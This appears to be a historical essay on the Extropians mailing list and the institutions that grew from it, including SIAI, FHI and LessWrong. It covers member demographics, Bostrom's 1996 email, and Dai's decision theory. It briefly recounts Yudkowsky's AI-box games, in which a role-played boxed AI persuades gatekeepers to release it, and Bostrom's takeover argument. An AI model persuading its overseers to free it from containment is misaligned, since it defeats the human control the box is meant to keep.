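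Burch was recruiting volunteers and conference guests in the same message, so he had reason to be positive. Still, his description fits Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Sandberg, who met people and tried out arguments on the list, then did most of their lasting work elsewhere. More and Sandberg have kept up the conversation for thirty years. In January 2026, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* covered an online debate about AI between the two of them, Vita-More and Yudkowsky.

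### Sex, country and politics

No proper survey of the list is known. In July 1996 Hanson wrote that he doubted subscribers really shared the attitudes in More's principles, and he proposed a survey to compare them with a sample of other people. He guessed that they mainly had in common "technical understanding" and a real excitement about the future.

The best figures on the share of women cover the Extropy Institute's paying members, who were not the same group as the list's subscribers or posters. In February 2001 one subscriber guessed that under 10 percent of the members were women, because women were a small share of libertarians and computing professionals. The institute's operations officer, E. Shaun Russell, checked and reported 12.6 percent. Amara Graps, an astronomer in Germany, had suggested 20 to 30 percent for Extropians as a whole. Graps (2001) said that more women took part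 in the list's discussions than eight or ten years earlier, and that about a third of the people at the conferences she had attended were women. Another subscriber suspected that many of those women had come with a partner, but Graps said this was mostly not the case.

Two of the first 18 people who took the personality quiz in 1999 (11 percent) were women, according to a follow-up message, but the sample is tiny and self-selected.

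Some women had left because of how men treated them. In February 1998, when men on the list again asked why it had so few women, a female poster replied that she had heard the question thirty times. She had been the first woman to post to a separate transhumanist list, where at least fifteen men told her she was unwelcome and two asked the owner to remove her. Over two years, many women who had read one or both lists wrote to tell her why they had left. She wrote in *Where are the Women?* (1998) that most mentioned misogyny and some had received crude sexual advances.

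The members lived mostly in the United States. When Crocker and another subscriber asked about geography in December 2001, Russell (2001) broke down the membership by location. Texas had 7.7 percent, the New York area 5.5, Canada 5, England 2.5 and Germany 1.8. He warned that the figures missed many people who shared the institute's outlook but hadn't joined, including a lot in Sweden and Australia. Bostrom and Sandberg were Swedish, and Broderick and Porter were Australian.

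Libertarians dominated the list at first. In *Call To Libertarians*, a participant recalled in 2011 that virtually everybody in the first couple of years was a libertarian or understood the philosophy well, though at least one person called himself a socialist. A subscriber who returned in November 1998, after about five years away, found that the mix had changed. He remembered the list as "completely anti-state," and its most centrally planned project as an attempt to buy an ocean liner and escape from governments. Now he found "a mixture of Stalinist central planners and Popular Mechanics." Another subscriber replied that the vast majority were still against the state and that the returning subscriber had caught them at a quiet time for such debates.

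Neither man had counted anyone. When a newcomer asked about political views in June 2001, one poster placed himself between libertarian and anarcho-capitalist. Another, writing from outside the United States, pointed out that political labels meant different things elsewhere. He wanted to be left alone and would leave others alone, which he supposed made him something like a libertarian. Libertarians probably remained the largest group, but by then people could post regularly without agreeing with them.

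### Bostrom's 1996 email

In 1996, in a thread about offensive content and styles of communication, Bostrom sent the list a racist email. He asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur when describing how he thought others would hear that statement. He says he apologized on the list within 24 hours.

The email became widely known in January 2023, when Bostrom was a professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute. He had heard that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing material, and published the email himself with a statement titled *Apology for an Old Email*. He called the email disgusting, said that it did not represent his views "then or now," and called the use of the slur repulsive. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences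 in cognitive ability, and called this a moral travesty.

He was less direct about genetics. He said that whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups was outside his expertise, and that he would leave the debate to people who knew more. He said he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but favored giving parents wide choice about genetic screening and some forms of enhancement.

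The chair of Oxford's philosophy faculty board told students that she was "appalled and upset" by the email, according to *Nick Bostrom*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. Critics also objected to the apology, saying that Bostrom had rejected the wording of the email without clearly withdrawing its claim about race and intelligence, and that a defense of some genetic selection did not belong in an apology for racism. The first objection has some force, because Bostrom wrote that the email misrepresented his views but declined to say whether part of the idea behind it was false.

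Oxford investigated and told Bostrom on August 10, 2023, that it did not consider him a racist or think that he held racist views, and that it believed his apology was sincere. He added this part of the university's findings to the apology on his website.

Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best if everything on the list had been "buried and forgotten," because people had long since developed its good ideas elsewhere.

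## 1998 to 2003: the organizations and mailing lists that participants started

Bostrom had a point, because people did take many of the list's better ideas elsewhere. Between 1998 and 2000, he and two other regular posters, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded several of the organizations and mailing lists where people took them. The table also includes two AI companies, Webmind and a2i2, which had weaker ties to the Extropians list.

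| Body | Started | Founders with known posts to the Extropians list | Other founders | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything-list | January 1998 | Wei Dai | None | No known budget |
| World Transhumanist Association | Early 1998 | Nick Bostrom | David Pearce | Free membership, volunteer work |
| Singularitarian list | April 1999 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | Free email service |
| SL4 | February 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | None | Free email service at first |
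| SIAI | July 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | None | Donations from April 2001 |
| Webmind | By April 1999 | None | Ben Goertzel | Commercial |
| a2i2 | By 2001 | None | Peter Voss | Commercial |

### Dai's everything-list

In January 1998 Dai, Bostrom and Hal Finney were discussing possible universes on the Extropians list, and Anders Sandberg pointed them to a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. On January 15 Dai (1998), in *algorithmic complexity of God*, wrote that he wanted to continue the discussion but was not sure this was the right list for it. Less than four hours later Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, announced a new list for discussing "the idea that all possible universes exist."

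This was closely related to his puzzles about coins and copies, because if every possible universe exists, predicting what happens next means working out which universe we are probably in, given what we have seen so far. Dai suggested asking what the full set of universes contains, how to divide our belief among them, and why the future seems more random than the past. He recommended Schmidhuber's paper, a paper by the physicist Max Tegmark, and Bostrom's work on the Doomsday argument as background.

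The list drew people from outside Extropian circles. Schmidhuber used it in December 2000 to announce a paper on computable universes (Schmidhuber (2000), in *on formally describable universes and measures*). Tim May, the cypherpunk who had left the Extropians in 1994, was posting there by July 2002.

Dai himself stayed with the Extropians. When he attacked Bostrom's sampling principle in June 2002, he sent the message to both lists and asked people to reply on his own list, everything-list. In that message, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002), he was answering Finney, who had asked whether it would be better to have two identical, very pleasant experiences, or one of them and a slightly less pleasant one. So the same people were still having much the same conversation more than four years later. Dai kept starting threads on everything-list until 2010, according to the *Timeline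 of Wei Dai publications*.

### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom announced the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to the Extropians on February 2, 1998. Its aim was "turning transhumanism into a mainstream academic discipline" (Bostrom 1998, *Announcement*). The WTA would publish a journal, organize conferences and tell the public about the risks of new technology as well as the benefits. Membership would be free. He mainly needed people to do work such as running web pages, designing a logo and setting up mailing lists.

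*FAQ*, a set of questions and answers posted to the Extropians mailing list in 1998, dates the WTA to 1997, possibly because of the planning that came before the announcement. But it also dates the Extropy Institute to 1988, the year the magazine started, so it is not a good guide to founding dates.

The other founder, David Pearce, is a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He set out the idea in late 1995 in *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Early the next year Mitchell Porter, the Australian who posted to the Extropians list, told him that this was a form of transhumanism. Pearce recalled in an interview (Pearce and Maitreya One 2017, in *Transhumanism 2017*) that he was not convinced, because he associated transhumanism with free-market fundamentalism, the optimism of the Extropians and the American West Coast, not with "a welfare state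 for bunny rabbits."

Bostrom changed his mind in 1997, after emailing Pearce some objections to the manifesto. Bostrom said in Lomeña (2007), *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce*, that Pearce thought he was corresponding with an eminent professor and then met a graduate student. By the time Bostrom announced the WTA, his own home page was on Pearce's website. Pearce has no known posts to the Extropians list, though he commented on a statement of principles that Bostrom posted there.

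Bostrom writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that he and Pearce wanted a separate organization to bring together transhumanists of all political views. They also wanted a more academically respectable movement, without the "cultishness" that some critics saw in earlier groups. He does not name the Extropy Institute, but it was the oldest and best-known group of its kind.

Max More's principles had favored markets over central authority. In March 1998, Bostrom drafted *Transhumanist Principles 2.1*, in which he wrote that most transhumanists believed in individual freedom but that transhumanism itself was "politically neutral." He also called for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions, and warned that a disaster or war involving advanced technology could end intelligent life.

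The two groups were on good terms and had many people in common. More and Natasha Vita-More both commented on Bostrom's draft. Vita-More also congratulated him on the new association and praised the picture on its website, which was one of Sandberg's. Bostrom (1998) replied in *World Transhumanist Association* that he liked it too, but that some people he had shown it to were unimpressed. According to *WTA Update 2*, by October the WTA's journal had published a paper by Robin Hanson on whether a singularity was near, and Finney had joined the journal's editorial board.

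The WTA stayed loosely organized until 2001, when Bostrom met James Hughes, a sociologist in Connecticut, and Mark Walker, a philosopher in Toronto. Hughes became its secretary. The association then adopted a constitution and incorporated as a non-profit, with a board elected by its members. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers still did all the work.

The WTA's most important contribution to later work on AI risk was probably its journal, which became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In 2002 it published Bostrom's paper on existential risks, which contained the kind of list he had suggested to the Extropians in 1996. Other academics could now cite a journal article for an idea from a mailing list. Since Bostrom had co-founded the WTA, this was a less independent test of the paper than publication elsewhere would have been.

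Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, described extropianism as one of several currents within transhumanism. Another was singularitarianism, whose followers focused on technologies that could produce greater-than-human intelligence.

### Yudkowsky's list for people with resources

Yudkowsky enjoyed the Extropians list but thought it was no use for getting anything done. On April 5, 1999, he told subscribers that he was starting a separate list for "Singularitarians," people who wanted to bring about the singularity as fast as possible.

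In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the original parent of the new one "as much as anything." He wrote that, at its best, the Extropians list was a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock." But people repeatedly complained that there was too little discussion of what to do now, that no participants had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the messages were poor.

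His charter for the new list dealt with all three. He approved each member himself, looking for people with time, brains, influence or money. Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he expected to relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. He hoped that poor enthusiasts would learn some practical sense from internet tycoons and pass on some of their own dedication.

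Members could propose businesses, ask for web space or report on their projects, but not debate philosophy or whether a particular future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky considered such questions legitimate but referred them to the older Extropians list, so anyone who doubted that the singularity would be good for humanity had to say so there.

The list must have launched on Sunday, April 11, 1999, because when Yudkowsky announced it on April 5, he asked people not to post until then. The charter gives the launch date as Sunday, March 11, and later chronologies repeat it, but March 11 was a Thursday.

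### A plan for an institute

On September 1, 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how many people they had started with, where the first money came from and how they had found volunteers. He also asked to see their charters. He wrote that subscribers could surely guess his reason but should not take it as a promise.

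Yudkowsky told the Singularitarian list about his own plan on September 17, 1999. He posted it to the Extropians list and two others on January 1, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed building a *seed AI*, a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but could redesign itself to become more intelligent. It would use each gain in intelligence to redesign itself again, until it surpassed people.

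He thought the job was too big for any one team, so he wanted to spread the work:

1. Volunteers would develop the basic architecture as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve.
2. Businesses would use it as a programming tool, at first to find errors in code. Even a modest saving would attract them because companies spent so much on software. An AI industry would grow up around the tool and contribute its own improvements.
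3. A non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and later for the seed AI itself.
4. The institute would run the final program on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010 and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was more likely than any other technology to wipe out the human race. He believed people needed to create a superhuman AI before they became able to fight a war using tiny self-replicating machines, because the AI would be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe. He also wanted Singularitarians to be ready to oppose regulation of AI or, if necessary, evade it, which might mean moving the open-source project to Australia or even China.

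In this document, AI was humanity's protection, and the main danger came from something else. The plan was mostly about speed and much less about the machine values that More and Sandberg had discussed in 1996.

### SIAI's three founders

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Timelines gives the date as July 27. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, gives July 22 and places the founding in Atlanta. The two dates may refer to different steps in setting up the organization. Yudkowsky himself gave only the month in a note he added to his plan.

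The Wikipedia article also leaves out Sabine Atkins. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and Timelines both name her as a founder. She told the Extropians in September 2000 that she was one of the institute's directors.

According to the Wikipedia article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, met on the Extropians list after both had taken part for several years. This is likely but not certain, because neither man is known to have described how they met, and the article is anonymous and dates from five years after the founding. The best supporting evidence comes from Sabine Atkins, who wrote in *Introducing another Atkins* (2000) that she had subscribed since the end of 1998 and had met her husband, Brian, on the list. She had posted only a few messages, under her maiden name, Stoeckel. So Brian was on the list well before the founding, and Yudkowsky had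 been one of its best-known posters since the late 1990s.

SIAI has stronger ties to the list than any other organization. All three of its founders posted to it, two of them met there and later married, and Yudkowsky asked subscribers how to start an institute.

### From building AI to making it safe

In early September 2000, Vita-More asked whether the new institute would do research on the coming singularity or "exercise a belief system." Yudkowsky, who was 20, answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that their analysis had shown this to be much more promising than any other course of action, and that time was valuable. Brian Atkins quoted the exchange in *Simplify! A modest proposal* (2000) and mentioned that someone else was already working on conferences and publicity.

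Not everyone on the list accepted that faster was better. In October, Yudkowsky urged subscribers to donate to the Extropy Institute. He argued that if it spent $1 million in its whole existence and contributed 0.01 percent to a successful singularity, that would be equivalent to saving 600,000 of the about six billion lives at stake, or six for every ten dollars. He doubted that the Red Cross could save six more people with another $1,000.

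The result depends entirely on the hundredth of one percent, which was a guess. Another subscriber said it was not at all clear that the singularity would save billions of lives instead of destroying them. Brian Atkins (2000), in *JOIN THE EXI! FUND THE REVOLUTION!*, replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly singularity. Atkins thought the Extropians' discussions made one more likely, because without them AI researchers would do "clueless stuff" that was more likely to end badly.

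Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI with benevolent goals. SIAI stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." In June 2001 it published his book-length *Creating Friendly AI* and a shorter set of guidelines that the Wikipedia article compares to Foresight's guidelines on nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky argued in the book that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers gave it. It would not be arrogant or competitive by nature, as people often are, and it would not automatically put itself first. It would also lack natural empathy, so its designers could not count on kindness they had not built in.

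SIAI still meant to build the AI itself. In its April 2001 announcement of its tax-exempt status, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, SIAI gave its long-term purpose as designing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans. It also said it was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects."

According to Timelines, Yudkowsky realized between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, so getting to the singularity as fast as possible was no longer obviously a good idea. By 2003 Bostrom's FAQ described singularitarians as people who stressed that a superintelligence must have ethical sensibility. SIAI kept the original wording of the purpose on its tax forms until 2007, when it added the word "safe".

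### Money and programmers

SIAI began accepting donations only in April 2001, so the founders presumably paid its early costs. In his plan, Yudkowsky had hoped first for foundation grants and then for support from Silicon Valley millionaires. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that asked for small gifts typically got 80 percent of their money from a few large gifts.

According to the Wikipedia article, most of the early donors were transhumanists and futurists, and funding doubled every year up to 2002, though the article gives no amounts. The institute did not hire its second full-time employee until March 2004.

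SIAI abandoned most of its original plan. Soon after the founding, Yudkowsky decided that a small private team could design the seed AI, so a whole industry might not be needed. In July 2001 SIAI launched Flare, an open-source programming language intended for the job. It later dropped the project, officially in 2003, after its staff concluded that inventing a language would not make up for their poor understanding of the theory.

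### SL4

Yudkowsky started another mailing list, SL4, a few months before SIAI was founded. The name stood for "Shock Level 4," the level on his scale for the most startling ideas about future technology. He thought most people could not think clearly about technology too many levels beyond what they were used to, and he wanted a place for those who could.

Timelines dates the list's first message to February 6, 2000. The list was certainly running by March 12, when a member passed on a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy's warnings. That message is quoted, with the list's address, in a reply, Greg A (2000), *washington post article*. Yudkowsky ran the list on the same free email service as the Singularitarian list.

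Members of SL4 argued about whether human-level AI would be safe unless somebody made a mistake, or dangerous unless somebody took great care. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, written by a member who came from the Extropians list, describes Yudkowsky arguing that it was dangerous by default. That member eventually agreed, but others never did. In April 1999 Yudkowsky had sent people elsewhere to discuss whether a future was desirable, but within a few years he was leading an argument about whether AI would be a disaster.

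The memoir is less useful for establishing who took part, because its author recalls Finney, Hanson, More, Drexler, Peterson and Goertzel as the big names of the time but is not sure which of them were on the list. Dai certainly took part, and posted to the list from 2002 to 2008.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested one popular answer to the danger, which was to keep a superintelligent AI locked in a computer where it could only talk. He played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, who played the gatekeeper, to let it out. He succeeded with the first volunteer in March and with David McFadzean in July.

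McFadzean, who worked at an AI company, was a strong choice of opponent. But there were only two games, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations private, so nobody else could judge how he had won. The results suggest that some informed people are easier to persuade than they expect. They are much weaker evidence about what a real AI could do.

SL4 stayed close to the Extropians. It held its first online chat in February 2002 on a server lent by the Extropy Institute. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) invited Extropians to meet its members but warned that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. Moderators preferred advanced subjects to repeated arguments about the basics.

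In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that SIAI needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers." He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality, an idea that probably led to the essays he later wrote for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

### Webmind and a2i2

Ben Goertzel's company Webmind, originally called Intelligenesis, was trying to build a general AI in New York. Yudkowsky knew of it by April 1999. In the charter of the Singularitarian list, he listed comments about "Intelligenesis's Webmind" as an example of a suitable message. The company closed in 2001, and Goertzel began again with a new one, Novamente.

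Goertzel wrote about the Extropians and knew several of them, but there is no known post by him to their list from these years. In July 2005 he replied to Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?*, on Dai's everything-list, which shows only that he was active in related circles. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for a book on general AI that Goertzel co-edited, and SIAI released a draft of the chapter in April 2002. Five years later Goertzel became SIAI's director of research.

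Peter Voss's company, a2i2, has a firmer link to the Extropians through McFadzean, the list's former administrator, who worked there with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. McFadzean reports this in *The Future Is Extropian*, an essay he wrote more than twenty years later to argue that Extropians were behind much of modern technology. He is still a credible source on where he worked and with whom. But neither Voss nor Legg is known to have posted to the Extropians list, and working with McFadzean does not make them participants.

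## 2003 to 2014: from the list to Oxford, LessWrong and DeepMind

In 2003 Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was still looking for an executive director. By the end of 2014 Bostrom ran a research institute and had written a bestseller about superintelligence. Yudkowsky had founded a popular website, attracted wealthy donors and, by one account, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to their first major investor.

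Former posters to the Extropians list took part in all of this, but most of the money came from people with no known connection to the list.

| Development | Known posters to the list | People with no known posts |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), 2005 | Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson | James Martin, who paid for it |
| Overcoming Bias, 2006, and LessWrong, 2009 | Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hal Finney, Wei Dai | Newcomers such as Luke Muehlhauser |
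| Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012 | Yudkowsky | Peter Thiel, a principal backer; Ray Kurzweil, a speaker |
| DeepMind's first funding, 2010 | Yudkowsky, as go-between | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, Thiel |
| SIAI's change of purpose, completed in 2013 | Yudkowsky | Muehlhauser, its executive director |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Bostrom, Sandberg | Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey |

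### James Martin's gift

James Martin was an information technology entrepreneur who became a futurist and then a philanthropist. Bostrom met him in the early 2000s. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, later told Bostrom that Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office.

In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough repeats a story that Oxford seated Bostrom and Martin together at a dinner for donors, but he warns that the details are hazy after twenty years. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile on Bostrom's website, quotes an unnamed early colleague of Bostrom's as saying that Martin was "blown away." In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, the largest gift it had received, and a small part of it paid for FHI's first three years.

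*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) puts Martin's funding for FHI at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2 percent of what Martin gave Oxford. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says the school's direct funding ended in 2012, but by Sandberg's figures another £1.2 million came through one of the school's programs over the next two years. From 2005 to 2016 the school supplied 60 percent of FHI's money. The reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20 percent each.

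Bostrom already belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty, and without a university post he probably could not have competed for Martin's gift. He had been trying to make transhumanism academically respectable since his days on the list.

### The first staff

FHI began with a director and three salaried researchers. One of the researchers was Anders Sandberg. Bostrom had known him from the list for about nine years and had used his artwork on the World Transhumanist Association's website. At his interview, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the philosophers and showed that he could design web pages. He started work in January 2006 and rented a room in a house owned by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, where Bostrom was also living.

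Ough identifies Bostrom and Sandberg as former Extropians and thinks they had a similar outlook despite very different personalities. Bostrom told Ough that he had been looking for brainpower and for people willing to work in areas with no settled methods. The list was one of the few places where Bostrom could have watched someone do such work for years, though he does not say that this is why he hired Sandberg.

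Robin Hanson became a research associate of FHI while remaining an economist at George Mason University. Eric Drexler, who had been an associate of the Extropy Institute but is not known to have posted to the list, later joined FHI as a senior researcher. Other leading figures came from elsewhere. Toby Ord, for example, was a computer scientist turned philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

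### From human enhancement to AI

From 2006 to 2008 the European Union funded FHI's first major project, on the ethics of enhancing people's mental abilities, a subject Sandberg had been discussing on the list ten years earlier. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on *whole brain emulation*, copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run it on a computer, which Extropians had called "uploading." Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap for it in 2008.

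The institute was productive but short of money. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg admits that staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. His history of FHI is an insider's account that he calls neither complete nor unbiased, but here he is conceding a weakness.

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković published a collection of essays, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Oxford University Press. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference and had written chapters for the book in 2005. He had no university degree or post, so the Oxford book gave his arguments about AI a standing among academics that SIAI's website could not.

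AI became a main subject of FHI's research almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it replaced the rest. A study group at FHI discussed the work as it progressed, and its members wrote related papers. In January 2011 FHI gave an early manuscript to people at its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. FHI then hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety.

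In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could end up controlling the future, and that its makers might have only one chance to give it suitable goals. The machine would not have to be malicious to be dangerous. In a fable he had first told in 2003, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Sam Altman, who had recently begun running the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, according to Ough.

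In his acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks several dozen people for discussions that clarified his thinking. They include Hanson, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, who had all posted to the list, and Drexler and J. Storrs Hall, who wrote for *Extropy*. Most of the others, such as the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, have no known connection with the list.

The connection between the list and the book is therefore strong but indirect. In August 1996 Bostrom proposed listing the ways in which intelligent life might destroy itself, and two weeks later More and Sandberg were discussing what values to build into superintelligent machines. But thirteen years passed before Bostrom started the book, and even then he did not plan it as a book about AI. By then he could also draw on Yudkowsky's later work and on colleagues who had never used the list.

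### Overcoming Bias

In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about why people hold false beliefs and how they might hold fewer of them. Sandberg describes it as part of FHI's outreach, so the blog and the institute shared people from the beginning. Yudkowsky became its most prolific writer, and Hal Finney also contributed. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney had all argued about the singularity on the Extropians list in the 1990s.

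Yudkowsky used it to write the material on rationality that he had planned as a book in 2003. He posted the material as a long series of essays, now known as the Sequences, and finished them in April 2009. They covered probability, common errors of reasoning, evolution, the meaning of words and why a powerful AI would not automatically share human values.

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson used the blog to debate how suddenly AI might surpass people. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could go from unimpressive to vastly superhuman very quickly, and that the first to do so might be able to impose its goals on everyone else. People called this takeoff "foom." Hanson thought intelligence depended on a huge number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge. He expected many groups to develop these gradually and trade them, so no single project was likely to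 get so far ahead.

Both men were extending positions from their time on the list. Yudkowsky's self-improving AI came from his 1999 plan, and Hanson had told Hans Moravec in 1998 that gathering knowledge might limit AI more than computer speed did. Anyone could now find the debate on a public blog and link to a single argument in it, whereas subscribers to the Extropians list had to pick such exchanges out of dozens of messages a day. SIAI, by then under its new name, published the debate as a book in 2013.

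### LessWrong

In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could write their own posts and vote on one another's. Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. The readers and writers who gathered around the two sites are now known as the rationalist community.

Finney and Dai followed Yudkowsky to LessWrong. In October 2009, Finney announced there that he had ALS, in a post called "Dying Outside." He wrote that he hoped to keep programming when he could move little more than his eyes.

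Some of LessWrong's most influential early writers came from the list, but most newcomers to the site had probably never heard of the Extropians. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel in which a scientifically minded Harry tries to work out the laws of magic. A quarter of respondents to LessWrong's 2013 survey had found the site through the novel. Several of SIAI's larger donors also first came across the institute that way, according to Timelines, and many of its visiting fellows had discovered it on LessWrong.

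### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai's work is the clearest example of research that moved from the Extropians list to LessWrong. In 1997 he asked the list what probabilities a person should assign after an experiment that might have copied them. In August 2009 he proposed on LessWrong that such a person could choose well without first working out those probabilities.

People usually revise their beliefs based on what they have just learned, then pick the action that looks best. In *updateless decision theory*, a person instead works out which plan would have looked best before they learned anything. The plan includes an action for each situation they might face, and they take the one for the situation they are in.

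Dai's 1997 puzzle shows how this works. A sleeping volunteer wakes alone if a fair coin lands tails, and with an exact copy if it lands heads. Suppose the experimenter offers everyone who wakes a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Should they buy it?

Someone who decides in the usual way needs the probability of heads, and the list's members had got stuck on finding it. Dai had found two reasonable answers, 1/2 and 2/3. The ticket is a bad deal if the probability is 1/2 and a good one if it is 2/3.

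An updateless decision-maker compares two plans, "always buy" and "never buy," from the volunteer's point of view before the toss, when everyone agrees that the probability of heads is 1/2.

1. After heads, two people buy tickets and each gains 40 cents.
2. After tails, one person buys a ticket and loses 60 cents.
3. If the volunteer cares about the total winnings of everyone who wakes, heads is worth 80 cents and tails costs 60. The plan gains 10 cents on average, so they should buy.
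4. If the volunteer cares about the average winnings per person, heads is worth only 40 cents and tails still costs 60. The plan loses 10 cents on average, so they should refuse.

The same method gives the highest price at which a ticket is worth buying. The last column of the table is for a different offer, in which the experimenter first tells the original that they are the original and then sells a ticket only to them.

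| What the volunteer cares about | Highest price if everyone can buy | Highest price if only the original can buy |
|---|---|---|
| Total winnings | 67 cents | 50 cents |
| Average winnings | 50 cents | 33 cents |

These prices match Dai's two sets of probabilities from 1997, one falling from 2/3 to 1/2 and the other from 1/2 to 1/3. On this view, the two sides could have agreed about the coin but valued the copies' money differently. Bostrom had come close to this idea in 1997, when he remarked to Dai on how copies should bet.

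The theory leaves open whether to care about the total or the average. It can also require a person to stick to a plan because it was the best one at the start, even after they learn that it can now only harm them. Many people find this irrational. A program that uses the theory also has to work out what would follow if it chose differently, even though its own code already determines what it will choose. Dai did not explain how, and SIAI's researchers later spent years on the question.

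They cared because software is easy to copy, so an AI might often have to decide what to do while other copies of it are making the same decision. Few people will ever be in that position. By the early 2010s Armstrong, who had no known connection to the list, had developed a closely related theory for cases like the coin puzzle at FHI, Bostrom's institute. Bostrom, Dai, Finney and Yudkowsky had discussed the same problem on the list in 1997.

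### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

SIAI moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December, Peter Thiel, a technology investor who had co-founded PayPal, promised to match donations to SIAI up to $100,000. Other donors gave the full amount by February 19, 2006, and Thiel joined SIAI's board of advisors that month. Thiel has no known connection to the Extropians list, but he was the institute's first very wealthy backer, and he or his foundation supported it until 2015.

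The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006, the year the Extropy Institute closed. SIAI held one every year until 2012. The Summits did much of what the Extropians' conferences had done, on a larger scale and with better-known speakers. According to a report reproduced by Chess Daily News, organizers expected more than 700 people at the September 2007 Summit at San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts, and Thiel was a principal backer. More than 800 went to the 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and Thiel, who had by then given SIAI more than $100,000, as Forbes (2009) reported.

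Near the end of that Summit, Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, asked a panel that included Thiel and Yudkowsky when they had realized that they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel said he had always wanted to be an entrepreneur and that once he heard about the singularity it was natural to get on board. Yudkowsky said that once he knew there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world."

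Thiel's support mattered because SIAI was still fragile. A month after the New York Summit, it discovered that someone had been stealing from it. It reported losses of $118,803 for 2009, more than Thiel's first matching gift.

Thiel and Yudkowsky later came to disagree completely. In a September 2025 lecture, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer," according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky.

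### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build *artificial general intelligence*, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, who had worked with David McFadzean at the AI company a2i2, knew the people around SIAI better.

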